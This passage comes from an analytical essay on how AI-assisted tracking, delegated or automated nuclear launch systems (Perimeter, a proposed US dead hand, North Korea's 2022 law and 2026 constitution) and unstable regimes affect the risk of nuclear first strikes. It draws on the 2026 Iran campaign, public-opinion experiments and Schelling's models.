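| 99% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.04 |

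Even a *p* of 99% is hard to reach, because the attacker has to find the launcher, follow it until the weapon arrives, have a weapon that works and then hit the target. If each of these four steps succeeds 99% of the time, *p* is about 96%, and the chance of destroying all 40 launchers is only 20%.

The 13% figure also depends on the independence assumption. If one new kind of camouflage defeats the attacker's software, many launchers may survive together. In the extreme case, a 95% success rate could mean a 95% chance of destroying all 40 missiles and a 5% chance of destroying none. The attacker would then be much more likely to destroy every missile, but a failure would leave it facing all 40.

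If each surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead, a missile shield that stops 94% of missiles, as in the earlier example with four interceptors per missile, would raise the chance that nothing gets through from 13% to 88%. No president could count on those assumptions, but the change in odds helps explain why rivals worry about strike weapons and shields together.

The defender does not know *p*, because it cannot tell which of its launchers the attacker has seen. The attacker is also uncertain, because it does not know what it has missed. Suppose the defender thinks there is a one-in-five chance that *p* is 99.9% and a four-in-five chance that it is 90%. It will put the risk of losing every launcher at about 20%, nearly all of it from the 99.9% case. If *p* is actually 90%, the risk is 1.5%.

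Software makes this uncertainty worse. A rival can see a navy laying sensors across an ocean and has years to respond. But if the United States gets better at analyzing data it already collects, nothing visible changes. Winter-Levy points out that other states may not know a breakthrough has occurred. They may also fear a breakthrough that has not occurred.

Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system need only be *perceived* as capable to be dangerous, and that one that almost works might be worse than one that does. The middle rows of the table show why. A leader who already expects war may be tempted by a 95% success rate, because facing two missiles is far better than facing 40. Yet those two missiles would, on average, survive to retaliate, so the attack could easily end in the nuclear exchange it was supposed to prevent. The defender, seeing the same figures, may want to fire before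 its launchers are hit.

### How an accident could begin

A country could mistake a rival's defensive movements for preparation to attack. In a crisis, a government that fears for its launchers will probably send them out of their bases, since launchers are easiest to destroy when their location is known. Software trained to recognise the signs of an imminent launch might classify this movement as such a sign. If the other side then strikes to prevent the launch, it will be attacking a country that was only trying to protect itself.

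This mistake is likely because real launch preparations are rare. Suppose a country sends out its launchers 500 times for exercises or safety for every time it prepares to fire. A model that recognises 99% of real preparations and mistakes 1% of the harmless movements for preparations would still give about five false warnings for every correct one.

The accuracy figures companies quote rarely help to judge this. The New Republic reports that a product from Rhombus, an American firm that sells predictive software to the military, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. That figure does not show how many predictions were easy, or how often the software raised a false alarm about something serious. If it misclassified 22% of cases of each kind in the example, fewer than one warning in 100 would be real. Rhombus officials also claim to have helped calm a flare-up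 between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation. The company's claim is the only evidence that the software prevented the kind of mistake described here.

**Spying on a nuclear network** could also cause an accident. An intelligence agency might break into a rival's command network in peacetime to learn where its launchers go. Access that lets the agency read messages may also let it block or change them. If the rival discovers the intrusion during a crisis, it can't tell whether the intruder meant only to spy. It may conclude that the intruder is about to cut it off from its own weapons, and respond by dispersing them or shortening the steps needed to fire them.

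The spying government would struggle to reassure the rival. It would have to admit the intrusion and explain how it worked, and the rival would still have little reason to believe the intrusion was harmless. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and also the hardest to assess, since defenders will use AI too. Better defences could also add to the danger, because a government that installs new detection software in response to a crisis may find years of old intrusions in the same week and mistake them for a coordinated attack.

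A conventional air campaign could also hit equipment that carries nuclear orders. The software may correctly identify a building as a communications site, but an image of the roof will not show that a cable inside leads to a missile brigade. American officials said their forces destroyed more than 2,000 command and control nodes in the 2026 war with Iran. If a campaign against a nuclear-armed country hit 2,000 nodes, and one in 500 also served its nuclear forces, it would hit four of those. Officers at a missile brigade that lost its link might know only that they could not reach the capital.

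Speed makes such an error harder to catch. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, reports more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 14 an hour. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, someone would have to check each target for a possible nuclear role, and the intelligence needed to do that may not exist.

Geist and Lohn think conventional weapons could be especially destabilising when used against nuclear missiles, because a threat to use them is far more believable than a threat to start a nuclear war. The country under attack might launch its missiles to avoid losing them, or retaliate after a failed disarming strike. In either case, its leaders would have chosen to use nuclear weapons in response to what the attacker considered a conventional campaign.

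### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and fought for 40 days before a ceasefire. The campaign is the best recent evidence on how well a modern military can find mobile launchers and kill a country's leaders. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the campaign is only partial evidence on whether a military could disable a rival's nuclear missiles before launch.

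Agahi describes the Pentagon using AI for intelligence analysis and target selection, and Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon also used it to support planning. The New Republic argues that AI made it possible to kill Iran's leaders so efficiently, but it cites no document that shows this. No public source establishes whether software located any particular leader or launcher, or how many more targets the campaign hit because of it.

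American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the head of the National Security Council, Ali Larijani. Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) also lists the defence minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards among the dead. Iran soon replaced them, with Khamenei's son Mojtaba becoming supreme leader. Its forces kept fighting, probably because local commanders already had authority to act. Some central control also survived. On 7 April Iran struck a Saudi petrochemical complex, which it called a response to strikes on its own petrochemical plants the day before.

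Estimates of how many Iranian launchers survived vary widely. In early April, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues) reported an American estimate that about half were intact. Israeli officials put the figure at 20% to 25%. Much of the gap comes from launchers trapped in tunnels, which Israel left out and the American figure may have included. The Pentagon called the report "completely wrong" and pointed to a 90% fall in Iranian missile attacks, but a country can also fire less because it is saving or hiding its missiles.

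Later estimates were higher. *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump's Hormuz Blockade for Months* (Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima, May 2026) cited a US official who said Iran had kept about 75% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles. President Trump had put the missile figure at 18% or 19%. *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that Iran had also regained access to roughly 90% of its underground storage and launch sites. Digging out a tunnel takes time, and that delay could decide a short conventional war. It matters less for nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear missile dug out two weeks later can still destroy a city.

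Even at the success rate implied by Israel's count, at least eight of the 40 launchers in the worked example would remain usable. If each launcher had an 80% chance of being put out of action, the chance of stopping all 40 would be about one in 7,500. The attackers also had weeks to search and air superiority they could not expect over Russia or China. But they did not need to destroy every launcher, and they did not use nuclear weapons, which can cover a much larger area.

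The most useful evidence may be that after weeks of bombing, governments with excellent intelligence could not agree whether a fifth or half of Iran's launchers were left. Warrior Maven relays a New York Times report that decoys made it hard for American commanders to know how many remained. A later US intelligence assessment put Iran's stock at between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". A president who ordered a disarming nuclear strike would need a far more accurate count before the enemy could reply.

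The war cannot show whether the United States would have risked the same strikes against a nuclear-armed government, how that government would have responded, or what its local commanders would have done with nuclear weapons after losing contact with their leaders. Even so, a ruler of another country who studies the campaign could reasonably conclude that his missiles are more likely to survive an attack than he had thought, but that his own chances are no better.

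### Whether arsenals will stay hidden

Experts were already disagreeing in 2017 about whether AI could find an enemy's missiles before launch. In May and June of that year, RAND held three workshops, each with 15 to 19 people, on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. Participants broadly agreed that AI could undermine nuclear stability, but not on how. At one workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on AI that generates realistic fakes, replied that states would use such fakes to hide their launchers.

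Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the technical problems were too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought that a system that barely worked could frighten a rival into striking first. "Subversionists" expected enemies to trick the software. This could reassure a defender that its missiles were safe or convince an attacker that it could hide a first strike. Participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood its errors. Many of the report's technical forecasts are now dated, but its argument about perception does not depend on how good the software is.

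Winter-Levy and Lalwani made the sceptical case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. An attacker has to find submarines, trucks and silos and destroy them at almost the same time, and it cannot rehearse on the real targets. The defender only has to create doubt, often by simple means such as decoys or faster trucks. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, and whether he would risk the country on it. Edward Geist has also argued that AI may help the hider more than the seeker, by improving deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

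Others think a large lead in AI could overwhelm these defences. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that it could make a disarming first strike feasible. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that a rival's superintelligent AI could create opportunities for such a strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress would change their assessment. The danger depends on whether AI improves faster than a threatened state can adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect military testing and political caution to slow the attacker too, but these are weaker protections than the physical limits on detecting submarines through seawater.

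Former officials also disagree about how long submarines can stay hidden. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, says the United States cannot count on hiding its missile submarines even for the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, does not think submarines will become easy to find soon, but he says even a 10% increase in the risk to them might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

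The dispute is partly about how much of an enemy's arsenal an attacker needs to destroy. On the classic view of deterrence, destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long given weight to *damage limitation*, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer reach their targets. On that view, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so even an imperfect tracking system is worth having. The sceptics are probably right that nobody can reliably disarm a major nuclear power today, but rivals know that a government that believes in damage limitation might attack anyway.

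The measures that keep an arsenal hidden can also be dangerous. Winter-Levy notes that crews who drive launchers faster are more likely to have accidents. Crews who use their radios less are harder to find, but it is also harder to send them an order to stop. A government that fears losing contact with its crews may give them authority to fire without a launch order.

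## How threatened regimes delegate or automate nuclear launch

A missile crew that can fire on its own authority can retaliate after its leaders are dead, but it can also start a nuclear war by mistake. The conflict between always firing when ordered and never firing otherwise is usually called the always/never dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver.

Feaver's *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992) contrasts two ways to control nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the weapons locked or in separate custody, so that nobody can fire them without the leaders. Under delegative control, officers hold usable weapons and may fire them in some circumstances. Assertive control fails if an enemy kills the leader before he gives the order, and delegative control fails if an officer disobeys or misjudges what is happening.

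A ruler who feels safe can favor strict controls against accidental or unauthorized launch, because his rivals are unlikely to risk their cities on a small chance that his weapons won't fire. The choice is harder for a ruler who expects to die in the first minutes of a war. If nobody else can order a launch, his death would leave the country unable to use its nuclear weapons, which gives his enemies a reason to kill him.

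### What each step towards "always" risks

A threatened government usually disperses its weapons first, moving them out of a few guarded stores so that one attack cannot destroy them all, but this puts more weapons in transit. In the 1960s the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air for this reason. One collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain in 1966, and another crashed near the Thule radar base in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes, conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a nuclear explosion at Thule could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, because it would have destroyed the radar.

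Mating a warhead means fitting it to its missile. If a state keeps the two apart, a thief or a rebellious officer needs both. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), a study of North Korea's options, describes how separate chains of command could hold the warheads and missiles until the leader orders mating in a crisis. After that, each crew has a complete weapon, and only a code lock, if there is one, prevents an unauthorised launch. A rival may also mistake mating for preparation for an attack, as it may when launchers leave their bases.

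Predelegation removes the need for an order. Threatened regimes are not the only ones to use it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Every British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The main danger is that a junior commander knows much less than a national leader about what is happening elsewhere.

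The Soviet submarine B-59 came close to this situation during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow when American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, later said the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo before other officers calmed him. Other veterans dispute this. By most accounts the captain needed Moscow's permission to fire, but he had the weapon and could not ask whether war had begun.

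Letting more commanders order a launch raises the chance that someone can retaliate after an attack, but also the chance of a mistaken launch. Suppose *N* commanders can each order a launch. Each has a 50% chance of being killed or cut off in an attack, and a 1% chance of ordering a launch by mistake during a crisis. If all these events are independent, the chance that nobody can retaliate is 0.5ᴺ, and the chance of at least one mistaken launch is 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

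| Commanders who can order a launch | Chance that nobody can retaliate | Chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 20 | About one in a million | 18% |

The first few commanders given launch authority provide most of the benefit, while each additional one adds to the risk of a mistake. But a ruler who fears that each commander has a 90% chance of being cut off in an attack may want 20 or more, because ten would still leave a 35% chance that nobody could retaliate.

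Requiring two officers to agree makes a mistaken launch much less likely. If ten pairs replace the ten commanders and each officer errs independently, the chance falls from 10% to 0.1%. But if the two officers in a pair are in different places, both have to survive to retaliate, and the chance that no pair can rises from 0.1% to about 6%. Putting them in the same bunker avoids that problem, but one false alarm on their shared screen can mislead both.

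### Perimeter

Automated retaliation goes further by letting a machine decide when the leaders are dead. The Soviet Union put the best-known example, Perimeter, on duty in 1985, after years of worry that American missiles based nearby could destroy Moscow within minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz outline how it worked, and the journalists David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson published fuller accounts in 2009, based on interviews with people who had built it. The sequence was roughly this:

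1. The leadership switches the system on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground shock and air pressure detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks its communications link to the leaders. If the link works, they can decide for themselves and the system goes no further.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and passes launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.
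5. If the officer launches, rockets carrying radio transmitters fly across the country and broadcast the firing order to the surviving missiles.

Accounts differ on the fourth step. Some writers have described Perimeter as able to fire by itself. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it, insisted that people in the bunker had to make the final decision. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but that the leadership rejected it. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not published its design, so outsiders cannot rule out later changes.

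The evidence favours Yarynich, but the officer in the bunker may be a weak safeguard. A single event could cause both the explosion and the dead link, so they are not independent checks. If one warhead exploded near Moscow, through an accident or a limited attack, it would set off the sensors and might cut the link. Accurate readings would then point the officer to the wrong conclusion, that the country was under massive attack. He would have little other evidence, and his standing orders might require him to launch.

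Yarynich also thought that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that his forces would retaliate even if he died. This argument is strong because a satellite false alarm, like the one in 1983, involves no explosion and could not by itself trigger Perimeter. The system lowers the danger from false alarms but raises the danger from a real explosion that is not part of a larger attack. Since false alarms are far more common, Perimeter may have been a reasonable trade for a state that would otherwise launch on warning.

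The benefit depends partly on when leaders switch the system on, and frightened leaders may leave it on for weeks. They may also rely on poor information. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their views of American aggressiveness. The biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. Perimeter was not yet on duty, but a leader would have been tempted to activate it at such a moment.

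### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (War on the Rocks) that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave a president too little time to respond to an attack. The United States might therefore need, they wrote, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The president would choose the responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack and direct the forces. As described, this system would automate more than Perimeter, which requires a nuclear explosion first and then leaves the decision to an officer.

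Few specialists agreed. Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine that an American dead hand should remain a "dead issue". General Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in September 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated to use AI. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote as thinking that AI could strengthen deterrence, want a person to make every decision on targeting and use.

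The main objection to automating launch is that a false alarm could start a war before a president had a chance to notice that the rest of the evidence did not fit. The sensor in the earlier example gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, so a machine that fired on every alarm would start a war in a little over a year on average. If two sensors with independent errors had to agree, the average wait would be about 11,000 years. But if one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second, the average wait would be about 114 years.

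American submarines already reduce the problem the proposal addresses. Faster enemy missiles do not make a submarine at sea easier to find, so a president who cannot decide in six minutes may be able to take six hours. Lowther and McGiffin's best answer is that a surprise attack would target the president and his links to the submarines. Protected communications and a clear line of succession would help with this weakness without letting software choose when to fire.

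Official promises of human control may not rule out automated retaliation everywhere. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that people must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but that once the weapons start flying "all bets are off". Automated retaliation belongs to that second stage, because it is designed to act after the enemy has fired.

### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea has written automatic retaliation into its published law. Under a law of 8 September 2022, if an attack endangers the nuclear command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The law replaced one from 2013, according to APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*. The 2022 law also gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over the weapons and allows him to use them first if he judges that an attack on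 the leadership is imminent.

North Korea's law sets a much looser trigger than Perimeter's. The command system only has to be in danger, even if there has been no nuclear explosion and the leader is alive. A conventional air strike that accidentally hit a cable used by the nuclear forces might qualify. North Korea also has no known missile-warning satellites, so its officers might have to judge what was happening from little more than explosions and dead phone lines.

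North Korea's law uses the word "automatically", but 38 North concluded in 2022 that people would probably carry out the launch, following an order that Kim had prepared in advance. They would launch available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets. The law also provides for a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from decision to execution. Analysts quoted in *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, considered the possibility that Kim might instead delegate authority to lower commanders in a crisis. They warned that this could raise the chance of a catastrophic miscalculation.

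Kim replaces his generals often, so the prepared order seems the most likely reading. It lets him keep sole authority while he lives without naming a successor who might become a rival. But after his death, nobody would have clear authority to cancel the strike or end the war. Kim may also doubt that the order would get through. 38 North notes that he would then be under pressure to use his weapons early, while he can still order it himself.

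The law's wording caused confusion in 2026. North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March, and South Korea's government disclosed the text in May. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* was one of several reports that the constitution now ordered a strike if an enemy killed Kim. But the sentence it quoted closely matches the 2022 law. The constitution's new Article 89 instead gives Kim command of the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the top state body, and lets him delegate authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation. Bulin distinguishes between the two texts in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, despite its headline.

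Specialists disagree about whether Article 89 changed anything. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. It links the change to dispersal, since launchers hidden in remote areas may lose contact with Pyongyang just when Kim needs them. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says Article 89 probably just publicises plans that had existed for years, and finds delegation in the 2022 law as well. That is hard to reconcile with 38 North's own 2022 study, which found nothing in the law about passing launch authority to a successor. The explicit provision for delegation does seem to be new, but neither 2026 publication shows that Kim has delegated anything.

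*North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (Kwon, 2026) reports a more worrying interpretation from Park Won-gon of Ewha Womans University. He thinks the change is meant to allow rapid and pre-emptive strikes, and that a nuclear response could go ahead automatically if Kim could not make a decision. The amended text permits this reading but does not require it, because the wording is only that Kim *may* delegate.

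The strikes on Iran may explain the timing. North Korea's parliament acted 23 days after they began and killed Iran's supreme leader. Andrei Lankov of Kookmin University, quoted in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, called Iran "the wake-up call", though he accepted that the policy might have existed before. North Korea's fear of such an attack is older. In 2022 Kim cited South Korea's Kill Chain plan in explaining why North Korea had to prepare for long-term tensions.

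According to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026), North Korea's official website Naenara published the revised constitution in November 2026, confirming earlier reports of Kim's expanded powers. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) lists greater authority over the nuclear forces among the main changes.

How North Korea's forces train may matter more than the legal text. Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, reports that they regularly rehearse tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, including authenticating orders. This suggests that crews still expect an order from a person, although it does not show who could send one. Han also estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 weapons and produces enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. As more of these weapons go to short-range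 units near the front, Kim Jong Un will find it harder to control them all in a war. 38 North suggested in 2022 that he might then delegate control of the tactical weapons but keep control of the long-range missiles. The delegated weapons would be closest to the fighting, where commanders are most likely to lose contact with Pyongyang and fear being overrun.

### Experiments on automated threats

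A government may also want its rivals to believe that a machine will fire. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away his steering wheel, because his opponent then knows he can't swerve. An automated launch system might work the same way, since software carries out its instructions regardless of the consequences unless someone programs it to take them into account.

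Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three experiments. The first surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023, the second about 1,060 in February 2024, and the third 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. All participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. At first the warning does not mention nuclear weapons.

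Participants then read that Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignores the warning. In the non-automated version, Putin himself decides whether to launch. In the automated version, an AI system will launch if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Western intelligence confirms that this system is on. Members of the public saw one version, while the MPs saw both in random order.

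In the first experiment, an explicit threat, automated or not, raised the share of people who thought nuclear use more likely than not from 35% to 56% and cut support for using missiles and aircraft from 54% to 45%. People who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the non-automated one, and the risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake more than 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20% compared with 11%).

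Some of that may come from the wording, which told people that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The second experiment dropped that wording. Automation still made the threat seem more believable and a mistake more likely, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs reacted less. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 39% for both kinds of explicit threat. They put the chance of mistaken use at 28% with automation and 26% without, a difference too small to be significant. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

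The 13-point rise measures public fear, and the experiment did not test how often a real system would fail. The MPs' answers are a better guide to how governments might respond, and they suggest a modest benefit from automation. Even that benefit depends on the rival believing that the system exists and is switched on. The scenario also involves conquest, where a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe. A regime's threat to avenge its own leader is more believable, so automation would do less to prove its will to retaliate and more to preserve its ability.

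### When the centre loses control

A leader who delegates launch authority assumes that subordinates will follow instructions, an assurance the Soviet Union nearly lost in August 1991. Officials who opposed President Gorbachev's reforms held him at his holiday house in Crimea for three days, cutting off its telephones and his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal from which he could authorise a launch. Two other officials had briefcases, and one of them, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov, was among the plotters.

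It is unclear whether the plotters could have launched anything. Bruce Blair concluded that the General Staff held the necessary codes, so senior officers had control in practice. By some later accounts, the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed not to obey the plotters on nuclear matters. The rocket forces also reportedly called mobile missiles back to base, where American satellites could see them. If these accounts are right, the country depended more on a few officers' judgement than on its procedures.

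The plotters of the August 1991 coup wanted to run the Soviet Union and had no reason to start a nuclear war, so the coup carried little risk of a deliberate launch. A false alarm during those three days would have been more dangerous, because nobody could be sure who was entitled to respond.

A coup can also look like an enemy strike on the leadership to a unit that knows only that it has lost contact with the leader. The Soviet Perimeter system would not have fired during the 1991 coup attempt without a nuclear explosion. North Korea's law does not require an explosion, and an officer there might mistake a palace revolt for an attack by hostile forces.

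The debate about Pakistan is more about the army's control of its own weapons than about a coup against the army. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but the military runs the arsenal through the Strategic Plans Division. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created the post of strategic commander, which only an army officer can hold.

Defenders of Pakistan's nuclear security point to its large guard force, staff screening and reported practice of storing warheads apart from missiles. Critics point to militant attacks on Pakistani military bases and the risk that insiders might help the attackers. Much of this disagreement is about peacetime. In a war, Pakistan would probably disperse its weapons and attach the warheads to the missiles, which would remove some of these protections.

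Pakistan's Nasr missile has a range of only about 60 kilometres, so it would have to operate near the front, where Indian troops might reach it before a launch order did. That gives Pakistan a reason to predelegate launch authority, although its officials say that control will stay central. Fear of decapitation could add to the pressure. During the four-day conflict of May 2025, India struck the Nur Khan airbase, which is close to the Strategic Plans Division's headquarters. *The New York Times* reported concern that Pakistan might see the strike as a sign that India could destroy its nuclear command.

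### Plans to seize another state's weapons

If a nuclear-armed government collapsed, other countries would want to secure its weapons before someone stole or used them. American officials have reportedly planned to do this in Pakistan, and South Korean and American planners have considered doing the same in North Korea. Such planning is prudent, but it can make the weapons less secure while the government is still in control.

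Nuclear weapons are safest from theft when they are kept disassembled in a few heavily guarded places, but foreign troops would also find them most easily there. A government that fears a raid therefore has a good reason to spread them out. If a raid on one site succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of seizing every weapon is 59% with five sites and only 12% with twenty. But if each site has a one in 1,000 chance of losing a weapon to thieves in a year, going from five sites to twenty raises the yearly risk of a theft from 0.5% to 2%.

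In 2011, after American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without telling its government, *The Atlantic* reported that Pakistan was moving nuclear weapons more often to hide them from the United States, sometimes in ordinary vans with little protection. Pakistan rejected the report, and no public evidence settles whether it was true. The motive is plausible even if the report was wrong, because the raid had shown that American troops could reach a target deep inside the country before Pakistan's forces responded.

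Suspicion also makes it harder for other countries to help secure an arsenal. After 2001 the United States paid for equipment and training to protect Pakistan's arsenal, but Pakistan would not show the Americans where its weapons were. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable the warheads. The worry was reasonable, since in war games described by Schwartz and Horowitz, many groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command did so.

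In September 1991, after the Soviet coup, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Gorbachev answered a week later with similar cuts. Bush's announcement gave Moscow a reason to bring its own weapons back to fewer, safer storage sites. This worked partly because Gorbachev did not expect Washington to use the opportunity to overthrow him. A ruler who fears that has much less reason to gather his weapons in one place.

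## Why an unstable rival makes striking first more tempting

The steps a frightened ruler takes to protect his deterrent can look to a rival like signs that he may fire soon. The rival then has a reason to attack first, and if the ruler knows this, he has one more reason to fire early.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

By the spring of 1958 the United States was keeping up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes of a warning. A news agency had reported that some had already taken off because meteorites on a radar screen looked like an attack. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, recounts how the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined that Soviet bombers might take off at the same time and meet the American bombers over the Arctic, where each side would conclude that the other had started a war.

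That year, Schelling (1958) modeled the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

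In Schelling's model, suspicion alone does not drive two stable rivals to attack, but one unstable side is enough to start a war, however steady the other is. Each side has a basic chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war, and both sides know both figures. Schelling scores peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and falling victim to a surprise attack at −0.5. With these scores, a side does better to attack once the other's basic chance passes 50%. If both chances are 20%, both sides wait, and worrying about each other's worries does not make an attack more likely. If one side's chance is 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too.

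The steady side's own strength can also tempt it to strike first. In one of Schelling's cases, the unstable side has a 60% chance of attacking. The steady side attacks first, partly because it might catch the other unprepared, and both score 0. If it could not surprise the other side, it would do better to wait, and both would be better off. A government that can find and destroy hidden launchers has the kind of ability that leaves the steady side worse off in this case.

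When two people are nervous, each one's fear makes the other more frightened and more likely to shoot. Schelling showed that calm governments can end up in the same cycle if they depend on imperfect warning systems. A government that thinks an attack is more likely will react to weaker evidence. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to retaliate against a false alarm, which gives its rival a reason to react to weaker evidence too.

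Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken launch during a crisis is 2% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 4%. If instability raises one side's starting figure from 2% to 10%, its chance settles at about 15% and the stable side's at about 9%. The stable side's risk of a mistaken launch more than doubles, even though its equipment and leaders haven't changed. If each side instead added all of the other's chance rather than half, the figures would keep climbing. Wilson traces this kind of model to Schelling's training in Keynesian economics, which studies how national income and spending raise or lower each other.

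In a modern warning system, the amount of evidence needed for an alert may be a software setting. Officers could change it in seconds, and a rival could not see the change.

### A threshold for striking first

The choice facing one government can be reduced to a simple rule. It is tempted to strike first if

*pL* > *S*

where *p* is the chance, as it sees things, that the rival will launch, *L* is its loss if the rival does, and *S* is its loss if it strikes first. It measures both losses against peace. Dividing both sides by *L* gives a threshold of *S*/*L*, and striking looks better when *p* is higher than that.

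Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, reached an equivalent result in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and called the threshold the "critical risk".

Let *L* be 100. If the rival's launchers are hard to find, a first strike leaves many of them intact for retaliation, so *S* might be 60 and the threshold 0.6. Suppose better tracking and missile defences cut *S* to 20, which lowers the threshold to 0.2, and instability in the rival's government raises *p* from 0.05 to 0.25.

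| | Steady rival (*p* = 0.05) | Unstable rival (*p* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers hard to find (*S* = 60) | Wait (5 is less than 60) | Wait (25 is less than 60) |
| Better tracking and defences (*S* = 20) | Wait (5 is less than 20) | Strike (25 is more than 20) |

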